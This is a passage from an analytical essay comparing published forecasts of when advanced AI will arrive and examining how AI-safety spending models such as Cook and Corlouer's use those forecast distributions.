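S is now software efficiency, S′ its rate of improvement, L human labour and C computation. The second equation gives f, the share of research tasks AI can do, which rises with effective compute CS and reaches one half when CS equals E. In the first equation, people work only on the tasks AI cannot do. When AI does half the tasks, people can put twice as much labour into each of the others, and when it does 99%, a hundred times as much.

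But extra labour has strongly diminishing returns. If α is 0.2, which is within METR's range, a hundredfold increase in labour multiplies research output by only about 2.5. The exponent β sets how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. Together, α and β limit how much the feedback can shorten the wait.

The earlier example can include a crude version of this feedback. Suppose AI becomes useful enough to double the growth rate of effective compute once effective compute is within a factor of 100 of the requirement. The table shows waits from the start of 2027, with the underlying slowdown still beginning at the start of 2031.

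| Cumulative probability | Wait without feedback | Wait with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 years | 0.5 years |
| 25% | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| 50% | 4.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 75% | 10.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 90% | 16.0 years | 12.0 years |
| 99% | 25.8 years | 21.8 years |

Feedback shortens the middle half of the distribution by 38%, from 7.9 years to 4.9, but the 80% interval by only 23%, from 15 years to 11.5, and the wait to the 99% point by only 16%. The tail shrinks less because feedback cannot start until developers build AI that is useful enough to speed up research. At the 90% point, that does not happen until 2035, when the underlying growth is already slow. Even if the last 2 powers of ten took no time, the 90% point would be 2035 and the 99% point 2044.

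In METR's model, the width of the forecast depends mainly on β and on how quickly capability turns into automation (v). The range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2. Going from automating half of tasks to automating 99% takes 3.0 powers of ten of effective compute at the low end of that range and 8.4 at the high end. At the January 2026 growth rate and without any speed-up, this would take 2.7 and 7.6 years, respectively.

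METR's median date for 99% automation of AI research and development is 2032. A date after 2036 would require both a high β and slow automation, unless someone deliberately slows progress or it hits a wall. METR uses "wall" to mean something like slower growth in computation and labour from about 2030, with no architectural breakthroughs and no new way of turning resources into better performance.

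METR also thins the tail by giving its inputs triangular distributions. These fall to zero at fixed limits, so no run can produce a date later than the slowest combination of inputs within those limits. The model assumes that AI never automates every task, which METR calls conservative, but this assumption doesn't add the kind of tail that comes from an input far outside its expected range. METR warns against putting much weight on the exact dates, because the model's author did not spend long on the parameter values.

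How a model handles the early stages of feedback also matters. In *Timelines Forecast*, the forecast behind *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) meant to phase in the speed-up gradually. In their example, AI research runs 1.1 times as fast as normal at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end. The multiplier should have been 1.87 halfway through, but a coding error made it 3.06. This error moved the model's median about nine months earlier.

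The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) forecasts when AI will fully automate coding. Its forecast is about three to five years later than those of the group's previous models, largely because it assumes a smaller speed-up before coding is fully automated. In August 2026, the group updated the model to include the time needed to train a new system before developers can benefit from better software. This change mainly lowers the probability of very fast takeoffs, in which more advanced AI arrives soon after automated coding.

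### Does the assumed curve decide the answer?

Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when a superhuman coder will arrive. They define this as an AI agent that does coding tasks 30 times as fast as an AI company's best engineer, where the company could run 30 copies for every human research engineer using 5% of its computation. Their simpler model extends the trend in METR's 80% time horizon. The best model in March 2025 had a horizon of 15 minutes. They assumed that the horizon would initially double every 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months.

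Lifland thought a superhuman coder might need a time horizon of 10 years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. That interval spans almost 14 doublings, and their effect on the forecast depends on how the doubling time changes. In the original model, the doubling time stayed the same in 45% of Lifland's runs. In another 45%, called superexponential, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, and in the remaining 10%, each took 10% more. The table shows the dates these rules give with his central doubling time and a working year of 2,000 hours, without feedback or other adjustments.

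| Time horizon required | Each doubling takes 10% less time | Constant doubling time | Each doubling takes 10% more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| 10 years | 2028 | 2031 | 2039 |
| 1,200 years | 2028 | 2033 | 2055 |

Under the first rule, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, so even infinitely many doublings take only 45 months (4.5/0.1). The time horizon therefore becomes infinite at the end of 2028, however demanding the requirement is. An uncertainty factor of 14,400 in the requirement moves the date by about 13 months under this rule and by 25 years under the third. Critics of the forecast therefore objected that the choice of curve had largely determined the answer in advance.

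The objection is strong against the first version of the model, which used exactly 10% in every superexponential run. A critic also showed that the historical data were not enough to identify the right curve, because another faster-than-exponential curve fitted them about as well but gave a time horizon of only a few months in 2030. The forecasters conceded that their choice of function was fairly arbitrary and that ideally they would have included uncertainty about it, though they found the critic's curve less plausible. They still thought that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility.

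They also had reasons for expecting some acceleration. A two-month project may need few skills that a one-month project does not, whereas a two-day task may be much harder than a one-day task. Cotra suggests in her February post that AI agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to manage much larger projects by dividing up the work, as companies already do with year-long projects. She doubts this will work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself be a two-month task.

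A discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog considers a more formal argument. Suppose that a human's performance on a task rises steadily with the time spent, and so does an AI's. The AI starts ahead because it is fast and knows more, but the human improves faster per hour and eventually overtakes it. The time horizon is the point where they meet:

time horizon = AI's head start / (human's rate of improvement − AI's rate of improvement)

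If the AI has a 10-point head start and the human gains one point an hour, the time horizon is 20 hours for an AI that gains 0.5 points an hour, 100 hours for one that gains 0.9, and 1,000 hours for one that gains 0.99. It becomes infinite when the AI matches the human's rate. A steady improvement in the AI's rate can therefore produce a superexponential time horizon without a sudden jump in capability.

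A physicist in the same discussion objected to the straight lines because studies of AI performance typically find that extra computation on a task brings diminishing returns and sometimes hits a ceiling. He also argued that a superhuman coder needs only a longer time horizon than a human can manage in a career, perhaps 10 years of continuous software work. Chess programs became far better than people without needing an infinite measure of skill. One of the model's authors agreed that exponential growth is generally much more common but defended superexponential growth for this trend.

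According to the argument from infinite horizons, the curve must become steep somewhere if AI will eventually beat people at projects of any length, but the forecast depends on whether it does so before or after AI can replace programmers. For a requirement of 10 years, the date in the table is 2028 or 2031 depending on the answer. METR found a similar sensitivity in the AI Futures Model, where changing how much easier or harder each doubling becomes can move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

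By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had reduced this dependence by also extrapolating coding uplift (how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies) and the annual revenue of the leading AI company. It gives uplift the most weight. In a simple version of the uplift extrapolation, Daniel Kokotajlo's median assumptions are that AI makes these engineers twice as fast today, that the gain above normal speed doubles every 5 months, and that a company could do without human programmers once AI would make them 20 times as fast. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings and puts the date in spring 2028.

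If the current speed-up were only 1.04-fold, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, the date would move to spring 2030. Starting with a gain 25 times smaller delays the result by less than two years because the gain is assumed to double every five months. A doubling time of 10 months would delay it by nearly as much. This method is less sensitive to the target than the time-horizon method, but it still assumes that the gain will keep growing almost exponentially.

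### From model output to an author's forecast

A model's forecast often has a different shape from its authors' own. Lifland and Jurkovic published both, and asked professional forecasters from FutureSearch to supply their own numbers. Besides the time-horizon model, Lifland and Jurkovic used a benchmarks-and-gaps model, which starts from the date when AI reaches a high score on a set of AI research tasks, then adds the time needed to close several gaps between the benchmark and real work. The table gives each median for a superhuman coder, with the 80% interval in brackets.

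| | Time-horizon model | Benchmarks-and-gaps model | All things considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, April 2025 | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2028 (2025–after 2050) | 2030 (2026–after 2050) |
| Lifland, May 2025 | 2029 (2026–2052) | 2030 (2026–2095) | – |
| Jurkovic, April 2025 | 2027 (2025–2033) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2028 (2026–2040) |
| FutureSearch, April 2025 | – | 2032 (2026–after 2050) | 2033 (2027–after 2050) |

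The gaps explain much of the second model's skew. Lifland's median for the time AI will need to learn to work without outside feedback is 6 months at the 2024 pace of progress, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 45 months. The gaps are also positively correlated in the simulation, on the reasoning that if one is hard to close, the others probably will be too. Long delays therefore tend to occur together instead of averaging out.

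Lifland's May revision moved both models' medians two years later, but it changed the spread of the forecasts more. The 80% interval for the time-horizon model grew from 14 years to 26, and the 90th percentile for the other model moved to 2095.

Authors do not always widen a model's range when they add their own judgement. Jurkovic's overall forecast has a later median than his benchmarks-and-gaps model but an earlier 90% point. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch attributes its later overall date to possible delays that have no parameters in the model: governments might intervene, a war or some other crisis might disrupt progress, and AI companies might stumble or not give superhuman coding full priority.

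The AI Futures Project's three current authors also disagree about how to treat their model's tail. Kokotajlo moves the model's date for automated coding one month earlier, and his forecast is slightly more confident than the model's, because all three extrapolation methods gave similar results. Lifland moves his date later to allow for unknown errors and possible shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead's version of the model gives a 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thinks this is overconfident and lowers the figures to 60% and 80%, which nearly doubles the chance that it arrives after January 2035.

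The similar results are weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be. The same people chose the parameters for every method, and they acknowledge that they could have unconsciously favoured their existing views. They tried to choose the parameters without looking at the results first, though Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before choosing his uplift parameters. The methods also share forecasts of computation and research labour, so an unexpected slowdown in either would make all of them wrong.

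Halstead also directly changes the distribution for the next stage, the time from automated coding to AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Because the model does not include automated hardware research, he sets the maximum wait in each run at two years, five years, ten years or no limit, with equal probability. In a quarter of runs, he also sets a minimum of six months to allow for unknown bottlenecks. These limits come from his judgement, and they cut off much of the tail that the model would otherwise produce.

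*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that independent institutions test compute-based models and compare their predictions with what happens. Those comparisons will have to account for a change in the AI Futures Project's forecasts, which since August 2026 have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, the project was unclear about whether its forecasts included government intervention. A planner who expects a treaty, new laws or a voluntary pause would have to add the resulting delays to the published curve, which would mainly put more probability in its right tail.

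## The forecasts on one scale

Published forecasts start from different dates, cover different sets of outcomes and report different quantiles. Simple arithmetic removes some of these differences, and in one case two forecasts that look very different are close after the adjustment.

### Counting from the date of the forecast

The 2023 survey's median for HLMI is 2047, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) panel's median for AGI is 2050. The dates are three years apart, but each was 24 years away at the time of the forecast.

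Waits can mislead as well. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 18 in the 2024 survey, a drop of 27 years. The forecast date moved 19 years earlier, from 2061 to 2042, and the other eight years are the time between the surveys. A researcher who still expected HLMI in 2061 would have reported a wait of 37 years in 2024, while one who believed in a constant hazard would have kept her wait at 45 years and moved her date to 2069.

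### Undoing "before 2100"

The panel's dates all assume that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median probability of 80% for that, so each conditional probability has to be multiplied by 0.8:

probability by t = 0.8 × probability by t, given agreement before 2100

The dates that marked 25%, 50% and 75% (2039, 2050 and 2065) now mark 20%, 40% and 60%. A straight line between the 2050 and 2065 points crosses 50% in about 2057. The 25% point moves only from 2039 to 2042, but the 75% point moves from 2065 to about 2091. That last date is rough because it comes from a straight line across 35 years. If the probability per year keeps falling after 2065, the 75% point is in the mid-2080s. There is no 90% point before 2100, since the curve has reached only 80% by then.

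This calculation combines the median probability with the median year, which may come from different people. Suppose one panelist gives a probability of 80% and a conditional median of 2080, another gives 99% and 2050, and a third gives 50% and 2035. The medians of their answers are 80% and 2050, as in the real panel, so the calculation gives 2057. But their own unconditional medians are about 2085, 2050 and 2100, and the median of those is 2085. Only the individual answers could show whether the real panel has this problem.

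The HLMI question is also conditional on science continuing without major disruption, but respondents did not say how likely that is. Accounting for possible disruption would lower the probabilities more for later dates. With a hypothetical 0.5% chance each year of a disruption that permanently ended AI research, the probability of HLMI by 2047 would fall from 50% to about 47%, and by 2110 from 80% to about 71%.

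### Years that have passed without arrival

An old forecast includes probability for years that are now over. Removing it and scaling up the rest, as with the survival curve, gives:

updated F(t) = (F(t) − F(now)) / (1 − F(now))

The 2023 HLMI curve reaches 10% in 2027, so about 8% of its probability falls before October 2026. The formula turns its 20% for 2031 into 12/92, or 13%, its 50% for 2047 into 46%, and its 80% for 2110 into 78%. On a smooth curve through these points, the median moves to about 2051. A straight line would give 2055, which is too late because the curve climbs faster just after 2047 than later. The median has moved about four years later in the three years since 2023, so the remaining wait is no shorter than it was then.

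The formula accounts only for the fact that AI has not yet arrived, but forecasters have learned much else. That fact alone would have moved the HLMI median to about 2048 by December 2024, but researchers surveyed that month gave 2042. The difference was larger on Metaculus, where the median for general AI was 2039 in October 2022. The formula would have moved it to the mid-2040s by now, but the actual median in July 2026 was October 2032. A newer forecast is therefore better than an old one updated with the formula. The 2023 survey is still useful for the shape of the distribution because Portfolio gives only medians for the 2024 survey.

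The formula also assumes that people agree the milestone has not arrived, which is safe for HLMI but less safe for looser definitions. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and 22.3% said that AI matching a well-trained person across a broad range of intellectual tasks already exists.

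### Milestones that no formula can align

A forecast of one milestone can't be calculated from a forecast of another. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* separates technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society, which may be decades apart. But the review, which language models mostly drafted, also says that full automation of labor (FAOL) requires economic deployment, although the survey asked respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

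Scott Alexander's estimates in *My AI Opinions* show how much one forecaster's dates can depend on the stage being forecast. His median for AI that *could* do 90% of knowledge-work jobs is 2034. He gives a 50% chance that AI *does* at least half of them less than ten years after that. If the two waits are independent, his median for the second milestone is somewhere in the 2040s.

Different definitions do not explain all the disagreement. According to the same review, people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

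### The comparison

The table groups forecasts by the quantiles they report. Skews are comparable only within a group.

| Forecast | Date | Milestone | Early | Median | Late | Quantile skew | Never mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%, 50%, 90%** | | | | | | | |
| Kokotajlo | Mar 2026 | Top human experts' level at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2027 | 2030 | after 2050 | at least 0.74 | at most 10% |
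| Ord | Mar 2026 | Transformative AI | 2029 | 2038 | 2126 | 0.81 | at most 10% |
| Lifland, time-horizon model | May 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2026 | 2029 | 2052 | 0.77 | at most 10% |
| Lifland, benchmarks-and-gaps model | May 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2026 | 2030 | 2095 | 0.88 | at most 10% |
| **20%, 50%, 80%** | | | | | | | |
| Researcher survey, average | Oct 2023 | HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 | 0.59 | none possible |
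| The same, updated | Oct 2026 | HLMI | 2034 | 2051 | 2118 | 0.59 | none possible |
| Researcher survey, average | Oct 2023 | FAOL | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 | 0.85 | none possible |
| **25%, 50%, 75%** | | | | | | | |
| FRI panel, as published | Apr–May 2026 | AGI, if before 2100 | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 | 0.15 | excluded |
| FRI panel, condition undone | Apr–May 2026 | AGI | 2042 | 2057 | 2091 | about 0.4 | 20%, with all dates after 2099 |
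| Researcher survey, updated | Oct 2026 | HLMI | 2036 | 2051 | 2097 | about 0.5 | none possible |
| Metaculus | Oct 2025 | General AI | Oct 2028 | Jun 2033 | Jun 2045 | 0.44 | 1–2%, with all dates after 2199 |
| Alexander | – | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2027 | 2034 | 2045 | 0.22 | not stated |

Interpolating between the 20%, 50% and 80% points that Adamczewski reports gives quartiles for the survey that can be compared directly with the panel's. After the corrections, each of the survey's quartiles is within about six years of the panel's. As published, the panel's curve looks compact and nearly symmetric, while the survey's seems to stretch far into the next century.

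The match is partly luck, because the survey's average includes disagreement that the panel's medians mostly leave out, and because the milestones differ. Still, removing the condition alone widens the middle half of the panel's distribution from 26 years to about 49.

The Metaculus curve remains much earlier and narrower than either, and none of these corrections can explain the difference. Its criteria may be easier to meet, its users may interpret the evidence differently, or its median may not reflect the views of a sceptical minority.

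### Epoch AI's review from 2023

In January 2023, Epoch AI put five models and five judgement-based forecasts into one format. The collection shows how much a forecast's tail can depend on the kind of reasoning behind it. Epoch called a model "inside-view" if it used detailed data on inputs such as computation and algorithms, and "outside-view" if it relied on broad historical base rates. The forecasts all date from 2023 or earlier and are not adjusted for the years since.

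| Forecast | Kind | 10% | Median | 90% | After 2100 or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Inside view | 2031 | 2052 | after 2100 | 22% |
| Whole brain emulation | Inside view | 2047 | 2064 | after 2100 | 12% |
| Semi-informative priors | Outside view | 2044 | after 2100 | after 2100 | 80% |
| Phase transitions | Outside view | 2042 | after 2100 | after 3100 | 79% |
| Insights | Outside view | 2060 | after 3000 | after 3000 | 85% |
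| Weighted average of models | | 2032 | 2089 | 3022 | 46% |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | Judgement | 2029 | 2059 | 2148 | 26% |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | Judgement | 2025 | 2039 | 2193 | 17% |
| Samotsvety | Judgement | 2024 | 2043 | 2104 | 11% |
| Cotra, 2022 | Judgement | 2026 | 2040 | 2077 | 3% |
| Karnofsky | Judgement | 2024 | 2060 | 2241 | 33% |
| Weighted average of judgements | | 2025 | 2045 | 2107 | 12% |

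The three outside-view models have by far the longest tails. The insights model assumes that AI needs an unknown number of major discoveries, and that researchers make them at the steady rate observed since 1945. The phase-transitions model forecasts the next change in the mode of production from the number of times the world economy doubled between past changes, such as industrialisation. Its tail depends on whether the modeller gives that number an exponential or a power-law distribution. Epoch AI suggests that the late dates correspond to futures in which AI still needs several unforeseen breakthroughs.

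The emulation model covers a different route to AI, simulating a human brain in detail. It draws dates for enough computing power, funding, brain scanning and neuroscience, and takes the latest of them. When Sevilla shared *Literature review of TAI timelines* (2023) on a forum, a commenter objected to averaging this model with the others, because if either route can succeed, the one that succeeds first sets the date. If biological anchors and emulation were independent routes, the chance that neither succeeds by 2100 would be 22% of 12%, or under 3%, whereas an equal-weight average gives 17%. Sevilla replied that other models, such as the outside-view ones, already include emulation implicitly. The objection is sound for these two models, but real progress on them would not be independent, since both need cheap computation. Emulation also had a weight of only 3% in Epoch AI's average, so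 averaging it in hardly affects the result.

The weights on the other models matter far more. Eight staff members at one institute each said how much they trusted each of the five models, and their weights on biological anchors ranged from 14% to 83%. Applying each person's weights to the listed probabilities puts the tail, the chance that AI arrives after 2100 or never, between 31% and 67%.

Epoch AI averaged the models' probabilities but took a geometric mean of odds for the judgement-based forecasts. It reasoned that models are rival sets of assumptions, while people's forecasts already take many considerations into account. The difference in method does not explain the gap between the 46% and the 12% in the table, because using the odds method on the models' listed probabilities would change their combined chance for 2100 by less than a percentage point. Epoch AI warns that its averages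 are sensitive to the method. This sensitivity must therefore be greatest at later dates, where the models' average does not reach 90% until 3022.

Some dates in the table also come from curve fitting. Holden Karnofsky, for example, gave about 50% by 2060, two-thirds by 2100 and more than 10% by 2036. Epoch AI fitted a gamma curve to the first two figures and ignored the third. The fitted curve reaches 10% in 2024, 24% by 2030 and 90% in 2241, none of which are Karnofsky's own estimates.

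### Where the forecasts agree

Almost every forecast in the two tables leans to the late side, partly because no date can be earlier than today.

Early dates also differ by fewer years than late ones. In Epoch AI's judgement group, the 10% points span 5 years, the medians 21 and the 90% points 164. But the early dates differ more as a ratio. Counted from the start of 2023, the 10% points are 1 to 6 years away, a sixfold difference, while the 90% points are 54 to 218 years away, a fourfold difference. A planner deciding what to finish before 2026 would have found the early disagreement just as serious as the late one.

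### How far the late side goes

The forecasts differ most above the median. Within the survey alone, the 80% points range from 2110 for HLMI to 2843 for FAOL. Ord's 90% point is 74 years later than the one from Lifland's time-horizon model, which forecasts a narrower milestone.

They also treat "never" differently, as the last column of the comparison table shows. When "never" is an option, some respondents choose it. In the Cybernews survey that Playtech describes, 3.9% of respondents said AGI cannot be achieved. Each respondent gave only one answer, so the survey doesn't show how likely the other 96.1% think "never" is.

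Some of this disagreement comes from how the forecasts label the probability left after 2100. The 2023 HLMI curve leaves about 22% for dates after 2100, the same as biological anchors and close to the panel's 20%. The survey's formula spreads that probability over later centuries, while the panel's question keeps it in a single category. Neither result shows how much of it people would assign to the 22nd century and how much to "never".

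### What the widths consist of

The HLMI survey curve takes 79 years to rise from 20% to 80%. Gamma curves based on the median answers suggest that the same rise takes about 30 years for a typical respondent who gave years, and about 60 for one who gave probabilities. Individual uncertainty could therefore account for between two-fifths and four-fifths of the 79 years. Most of the rest comes from disagreement between respondents, and a little comes from combining the two question formats.

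The FAOL curve takes 792 years to make the same climb, while the median answers from people who named years suggest a span of about 40 years. Nearly all of the published curve's width comes from disagreement and from extending gamma curves far past the last answer. The centre of the forecast is also unstable. *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* notes that FAOL dates have been much more volatile than HLMI dates.

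The panel's width mostly reflects individual uncertainty, within the limit set by the question, and disagreement would widen it further. The widths published by Ord, Kokotajlo and Alexander also mainly reflect their own uncertainty, although Alexander deliberately leaves room for other people's views. Ord's median is only eight years from Kokotajlo's, while his 80% interval is 97 years long, so most of that width cannot come from hedging between the two medians.

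Lifland's two models show the effect of method most clearly, because the forecaster, the milestone and the month are the same. Their 10% points are in the same year, their medians are one year apart, and their 90% points are 43 years apart.

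## Which features of the distribution the timing models use

The 43-year gap between the 90% points of Lifland's two models matters to a funder only if it would change what she does with her money. She can use timing models to check whether it would. Most of them take one or two dates from a forecast, fill in the rest of the curve with a standard formula, and give little or no weight to AI arriving after this century.

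### Turning two dates into a spending schedule

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, imagine a single funder who controls all the money that the effective altruism community, a movement of donors and researchers who try to do as much good as possible, has set aside for risks from AI. Each year she spends some of it on safety research and some on influence over AI developers, and she invests the rest. The more research and influence she has built up when AGI arrives, the better the chance that it goes well. She chooses the schedule that maximises

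U = ∫ f(t) × Q(t) × e^(−δt) dt

where f(t) is the density of the timeline distribution, Q(t) is the chance of success if AGI arrives at time t, and δ is a discount rate. They set δ at 2% a year to allow for other catastrophes and for anything else that could make the work useless. A success in 2100 then counts for 21% as much as a success in 2022.

The user enters two dates with their probabilities, and the model fits a lognormal curve to them. Cook and Corlouer quote the Metaculus forecast of October 2022, which had a 25% point of 2030, a median of 2040 and a 75% point of 2072. No lognormal starting in 2022 passes through all three dates, so the user has to pick two, and the choice affects the tail. The 25% point and the median give a 90% point of 2106, the 25% and 75% points give 2136, and the median and the 75% point give 2147.

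Their own cases follow Metaculus only loosely. The case with a median of 2040 reaches 75% probability in 2060, twelve years before the Metaculus forecast does. The table shows what their inputs imply, counting from the start of 2022.

| Case | Dates entered | 10% point | 90% point | Probability after 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030, main model | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2030 | 2025 | 2041 | under 0.1% |
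| 2030, alternate model | 50% by 2030, 75% by 2040 | 2023 | 2059 | 3% |
| 2040, both models | 50% by 2040, 75% by 2060 | 2026 | 2096 | 9% |
| 2050, both models | 50% by 2050, 75% by 2075 | 2030 | 2116 | 14% |

The two curves for 2030 share a median, but their 90% points are 18 years apart.

Under the best schedules in the main model, the funder spends 5% to 35% of its capital a year during the 2020s. Cook and Corlouer estimated that the community was spending at most 3%. The next table gives their approximate averages for the best schedules from 2022 to 2030. "Difficulty" refers to how likely success would have been if AGI had arrived in 2022 (25%, 10% or 4%) and how quickly more preparation raises that chance.

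| Difficulty | 2030 median | 2040 median | 2050 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Earlier medians go with faster spending in every row, but the width of the curve changes along with the median. The 2030 curve is by far the narrowest, even relative to its median, and none of the nine cases changes only the width. So the table doesn't show how much of the drop from 35% to 8% comes from the later median and how much from the wider spread.

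That matters for anyone who wants to apply the results today. The Metaculus median for general AI was about six years away in July 2026, which makes the 2030 case, then eight years away, look like the closest match. But the last Metaculus reading with quartiles, from October 2025, was much wider. Its 75% point was 2.6 times as far away as its median, compared with 1.6 times in the 2030 case. (A lognormal suits that reading well, since the median was also 2.6 times as far away as the 25% point.)

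The lognormal is also symmetric in ratios around its median, so stretching the late side of the curve stretches the early side too. Suppose a user keeps the 2040 median but moves the 75% date from 2060 to Metaculus's 2072, because she thinks AGI could take much longer. The chance of arrival within two years rises from 2.4% to 7.3%, although she has changed her mind only about the late side.

The spending rates depend on much besides timelines. For example, a funder who starts with ten times as much money should spend a larger share of it each year. Cook and Corlouer based their estimate of the community's money partly on the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the following month. When they drew nearly all the inputs at random instead of fixing them, the best constant rate was 4–6% a year.

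### A warning before arrival

The model can include a "fire alarm", a period just before AGI arrives in which the funder knows the date, but the nine cases leave it out. Her expected success rises by 36% if the alarm lets her spend 10% of her money over six months, and by 56% if it lets her spend 20% over a year. Cook and Corlouer found that the alarm increased spending, though one might expect a warning to favour saving.

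These percentages deserve less trust than the main results. A reader who checked the equations pointed out that the value of spending after the alarm seemed to depend on the unit of money, which it should not. The main results do not have this problem because they assume no spending after an alarm.

After a warning, the funder knows the date and no longer needs the forecast, but the warning comes only at the end. Until then, the funder needs the whole distribution to decide how much research to have in place when the warning comes.

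### Why effort can peak after the most likely year

The alternate model covers people and organisations as well as money. A community has a stock of capacity, such as skills, trust and funds, which grows if left alone. The community can also "crunch", using up capacity on direct work that helps immediately but soon loses its value. In every case, the heaviest crunching begins after the most likely year for AGI to arrive.

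One reader found this so counterintuitive that he wondered whether it refuted the model. The reason given in the post is that waiting is better as long as capacity grows faster than the probability of AGI declines, after allowing for the discount rate.

The shape of the lognormal makes this result less surprising. Its peak comes long before its median, so in the 2040 case the most likely year is 2027, and the chance that AGI has arrived by then is only 13%. A community that crunches after 2027 can still do so before AGI arrives in most of the distribution. After the peak, the density never falls by more than about 6% a year, while capacity in the model grows by 40% a year at first and eventually by 20%. Diminishing returns and growing competition for influence keep the community from waiting indefinitely.

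The growth assumption is easier to dispute than the timing of the peak. If capacity grew by only 3% a year, waiting past the most likely year would be much harder to justify.

### What it costs to have the wrong timeline

In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) used the same models to estimate the value of better forecasts. He compared a short timeline with a medium one from Metaculus and mixed the two in different proportions.

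| Weight on short timeline | 25% point | Median | 75% point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2025 | 2027 | 2030 |
| 75% | 2025 | 2028 | 2034 |
| 50% | 2026 | 2030 | 2041 |
| 25% | 2027 | 2033 | 2051 |
| 0% | 2030 | 2039 | 2060 |

If a funder who is nearly certain of the medium timeline becomes nearly certain of the short one, changing her schedule to match raises her expected success by about 40%, judged by her new beliefs. Changing from the short timeline to the medium one raises it by about 20%. However, Cook also writes that people who are very confident in short timelines have more to gain, particularly if safety is hard, which seems to reverse the order of these two gains. The size of the gains is therefore more informative than which of them is larger.

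Shifting less than ten percentage points of probability from one timeline to the other brings little or no gain, and even raising one timeline's probability from 40% to 60% brings very little.

If *c* is the weight on the short timeline, the expected success of any schedule is c × U(short) + (1 − c) × U(medium). Close to the best schedule, small adjustments change this total very little, so the loss from using a slightly wrong *c* grows roughly with the square of the error. If an error of 100 points causes a 40% loss, an error of 10 points causes a loss of about 0.4%. The square rule is only an approximation, but it explains why a funder can be quite vague about her forecast without losing much, yet lose a lot if she is confidently wrong.

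The advice to spend more held under both timelines because, as Cook notes, the community was spending less than was optimal even for the medium timeline.

### A two-century cut-off

Michael Dickens's *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a smaller model. AGI arrives on a lognormally distributed date and kills everyone unless donors have paid for enough safety research, but how much is enough is uncertain. If AGI is safe, the donors' payoff is the logarithm of the money they have left. To keep the calculation manageable, the donors decide only once a decade how much to spend, and the model covers only two centuries.

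Dickens takes a single number from published forecasts, a survey median of about 2050. The standard deviation is a separate input, and Dickens doesn't state its value. With that median, the donors should spend nothing while AGI is very unlikely, about 3% a year when the date is within a few decades of the median, and less afterwards. If the median is a decade away, they should spend 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% a year after that. If it is a century away, they should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

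To illustrate the lognormal, Dickens mentions a 50% chance of AGI within 30 years and 95% within 300. The cut-off at 200 years removes about 9% of that curve's probability, but this 9% accounts for more than half of the curve's mean wait of 80 years. The loss matters because the model's total depends on the mean wait. The model has no discount rate, and the logarithm of invested money rises by the same amount each year, so the payoff from a safe arrival keeps rising with the wait.

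The 200-year cut-off could bias the recommended spending in either direction. Counting later arrivals would raise the value to donors of saving, but also of research that made those arrivals safe. Running the model with a later cut-off would show which way the bias goes.

### A constant hazard and a 40-year plan

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *The benefit of intervening sooner* models how much it helps to start a long project earlier. The example is a plan to increase human intelligence and have the resulting people make AGI safe. The plan takes a minimum of 20 years plus ten stages that average two years each, so it takes 40 years on average. Until it is complete, there is a constant 5% chance each year of disaster from AGI. If the plan were never completed, the median time to disaster would be under 14 years, and the chance of disaster would reach 90% after about 45 years.

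The post takes none of this from a published forecast, and it assumes that AGI is certain to be disastrous without the plan. Starting in 5 years instead of 10 then has a 2.3% chance of preventing disaster, and starting in 10 years instead of 15 has a 1.8% chance. If the yearly chance of AGI is 3% instead of 5%, the 1.8% rises to 3.1%. Starting earlier is more valuable here when AGI comes later, because under the shorter timeline the plan usually finishes too late whenever it starts.

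Benson-Tilsen uses only a constant hazard, but the same calculation works for the three curves from the first section, which all have a 12-year median.

| | Exponential | Lognormal | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the plan finishes in time if it starts in 5 years | 8% | 11% | 21% |
| Gain from starting in 5 years instead of 10 | 2.0 points | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |

The power law gives more than twice the exponential's chance of success, as it did for the 40-year project in the first section. The gain from starting earlier depends on how much probability lies in the few years around the plan's completion, and the two distributions put nearly the same amount there. A long right tail can therefore be a strong reason to pursue a slow plan without being any reason to start it sooner.

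### Two periods instead of a curve

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) divides the future into "soon", the next 20 years, and "later", the 50 years after that, instead of choosing a probability curve for when AI arrives. He leaves out cases where AI arrives more than 70 years from now or never, because current work is probably less important in those cases.

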